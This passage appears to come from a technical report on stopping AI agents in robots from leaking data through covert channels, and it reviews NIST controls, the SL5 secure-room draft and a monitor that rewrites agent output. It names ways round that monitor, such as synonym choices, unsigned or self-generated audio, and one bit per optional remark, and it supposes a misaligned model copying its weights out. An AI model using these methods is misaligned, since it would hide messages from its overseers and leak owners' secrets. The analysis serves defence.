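| SC-15(3), secure work areas | Disable or remove collaborative devices, such as video-conferencing equipment | Rules out a voice assistant instead of making it safer |
| PE-19(1), emissions | Follow national emissions policies, formerly TEMPEST | Does not address what a device picks up |
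| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Prevent data from leaving, and test the defences | Suggested techniques are mostly for networks |

NIST publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. According to CSF Tools, SC-31 (covert channel analysis) is not in any of these baselines, or in those for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. An organisation could therefore meet the high baseline for a robot without looking for covert channels.

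NIST's guidance, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, recommends covert channel analysis where information might cross between security domains, such as in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. Under an optional addition to the guidance, organisations also test some of the channels they identify to find out which are exploitable. For a robot, that could mean trying to recover a message from its speaker or movements in the room where it will work.

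UpGuard's *SC-42* lists microphones, cameras, satellite positioning receivers and accelerometers among the sensors the control covers. The control's disclosure rule would be useful for home robots, since the Unitree G1's microphones recorded without any indicator. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists another control in the same family, SC-41, which covers access to ports and input/output devices. This is the subject closest to a device broker.

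NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, also proposes separate versions of the catalogue for single AI agents and for groups of agents. It lists no draft of either, so developers cannot yet rely on it for rules about an agent's speakers or motors.

#### Secure rooms and the SL5 draft

ICD 705 is the US intelligence directive on secure rooms for the most sensitive information. It took effect in 2010, and its specifications cover construction, alarms, access, soundproofing and TEMPEST protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts these rules to AI laboratories, citing the March 2020 specifications. The standard, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, aims to protect AI models against the most capable state attackers.

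The draft would put all the protected computers in "Red Zones", rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings that block sound and radio. It would ban microphones, cameras and all wireless devices inside and require staff to physically remove or disable wireless hardware. The computers that hold a model's weights would sit in further isolated areas, where hardware limits the rate at which data can leave over the network.

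This limit would hold even if the monitoring software missed a theft. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that it works only if the model is much larger than the output the laboratory must let through. It would not protect a short secret, and it does not apply to sound or radio, which the draft relies on the room's shielding to block.

The draft recognises that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out, but defers measures specific to that threat to later versions. It also leaves open the bandwidth limit and how strong the rack shielding must be. AI models would run research experiments in confined environments away from the weights but still inside a Red Zone. This arrangement is sensible for physical channels, because an agent that can run its own code has the best access to them.

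#### The 1993 bandwidth thresholds

The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), one of the *Rainbow Books* on computer security, recommends eliminating channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible and slowing any that remain to 1 bit per second or less. Operators should be able to audit channels above 0.1 bits per second and can ignore slower ones.

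These thresholds are strict for physical channels. Even a cooling fan can exceed the lower one, since Fansmitter's top rate was 15 bits per minute. MIRI's allowance for data centres is thousands of times higher than the upper one because it is meant to prevent the transfer of large files.

The guide says that no specific policy justifies the two numbers, and gives two examples to show that the right limit depends on the secret. In the first, a system processes 10,000 satellite images and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. An hour of leakage would reveal 18 images, less than 0.2% of the total, so the guide calls the threat negligible. In the second, a 64-bit encryption key is valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak it in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. Even BitWhisper's top rate of 8 bits an hour slightly exceeds that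 limit.

An operator should therefore first identify the smallest valuable secret the agent knows and how long it stays valuable. The guide also distinguishes estimates, which give a channel's maximum rate before any defence, from tests, which measure what still gets through once defences are in place. A robot's operator needs both, because a filter that looks sufficient from the estimate may fail on the actual speaker.

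### Messages in ordinary speech

None of these controls can show whether an ordinary-sounding sentence contains a hidden message. A robot might say "I'll start the washing" or "I will start the washing", and a listener who had agreed on a code, possibly a legitimate guest, could read one as 0 and the other as 1.

Logs do not solve this problem. According to the 1993 guide, a sender can encrypt information before leaking it, so an auditor generally cannot tell what leaked or even distinguish the leak from noise. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) cites work on hiding data in AI-generated text so that no statistical test can detect it.

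#### Altering messages instead of detecting codes

Metere, who works at the company Enclawed, proposes that a monitor change an agent's messages before releasing them, to remove any hidden code. The monitor replaces synonyms with one standard word and standardizes the use of contractions and of active or passive sentences. A stronger option is to have a separate language model rephrase the whole message. The monitor can also release messages at a fixed pace and limit how much suspicious content goes to each destination.

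Sound needs different treatment because heavy filtering would ruin speech and music. Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish genuine audio from data converted into audible tones. The monitor therefore checks for a digital signature. Approved programs, such as a speech synthesiser, sign their audio with keys that the operator's system trusts, and signed audio passes unchanged. The monitor removes inaudible and very faint components from unsigned audio, and an operator can block unsigned audio altogether.

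To measure what survives, Metere hides random bits in messages, passes them through the monitor and tries to recover them. The measure is the mutual information between the hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability of each pair of hidden and recovered bits, p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each value separately, and the sum covers all four possible pairs. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the result is 1 bit when the receiver is always right and 0 when it does no better than guessing. A receiver that is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, still gets about 0.53 bits of information from each hidden bit.

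#### What the tests support

Metere tested 15 ways of hiding data in text, images, sound and timing. With every defence active, 14 had no measurable capacity left. The receiver's accuracy for ultrasonic tones fell from 100% to 52.7%, close to guessing. Rounding release times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing output at a fixed pace closed it. The same difference is likely to apply to a robot's motor commands.

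The results are good evidence that the defence works against those 15 methods, but Metere built both the attacks and the defence. An attacker who knows the synonym list can use words that are not on it. Rephrasing the text with a model should handle more of these cases, but Metere did not measure this because the output varies and it requires a live model. The model can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in the text it rephrases. The default settings only log suspicious word choices, and they left the synonym channel fully open.

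Signatures also work poorly for a voice model that generates its own sound. If the operator approves the model as a source, the monitor exempts exactly the audio the operator wants to check. Signatures work better when the agent writes text, the monitor rephrases it and a separate synthesiser reads it aloud. Per-destination limits are also hard to apply to speech, because everyone in earshot hears the same sentence.

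Metere accepts that some capacity always remains, because an agent can convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. If a robot has 50 opportunities a day to make an optional remark, that choice alone could carry up to 50 bits a day, enough to leak a 256-bit key in just over five days. Rephrasing also has to preserve a message's meaning, so it cannot stop a robot from telling a guest that the owner will be away until Friday.

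### A home robot with a voice interface

Consider a wheeled robot with one arm that tidies a flat, answers questions and controls the lights. A hosted voice model handles the conversation, and a broker on the robot controls its speaker, sensors and motors. Each control makes the robot less useful in some way:

| Control | On this robot | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded parts | No Bluetooth; a switch that disconnects the microphones | No wireless headphones; no voice commands while the switch is off |
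| Sound limit | 16,000 samples a second, so nothing above 8 kHz | Clear speech, but dull music |
| Sensor limit | Obstacle map and averaged motion readings | The agent cannot diagnose a faulty sensor from raw data |
| Motor limit | Approved movements, released at fixed intervals | Slower work and fewer new tasks |
| Second route | Phone prompt for locks, purchases and calls | Less hands-free use |
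| Speaker recorder | A week of recordings kept on the robot | Extra hardware and storage, and some loss of privacy |
| Device list | No voice purchases or unlocking on nearby speakers | Other devices become less convenient |

The second route is the best trade-off because it addresses the threat with the most direct evidence, an outsider giving the agent commands, and interrupts the owner for only a few actions. Suppose a video plays an inaudible instruction to unlock the front door. Even if the microphone registers it and the model tries to carry it out, the door stays locked unless the owner approves the prompt. Someone who cannot use a touchscreen would need an alternative, such as a large physical button.

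The motor limit has the biggest drawback. In the Artificial Analysis tests, language models practised tasks and kept the code they had written, and a list of approved movements would prevent this. As a compromise, the broker could accept new movement programs from the agent, check their speed and force, and run them only while the owner is present. This would preserve more of the robot's ability to learn, but it would also give the agent finer control over the motors.

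Fixed pacing makes sense for motor commands that do not need a quick response. For speech, it would add an awkward pause before every reply, and rephrasing each sentence would add more delay. Most households have too few secrets worth stealing through physical side channels to justify either delay.

Keeping those secrets from the agent is easier. The broker can store the alarm code and the lock's digital key and use them when the owner approves a request, so the agent never receives them. This doesn't work for the family's routine, because the robot needs that information to vacuum without disturbing anyone. The owner can set the robot to delete old schedules or refuse to discuss schedules with guests, but it will then be less helpful to a relative who asks when everyone will be home.
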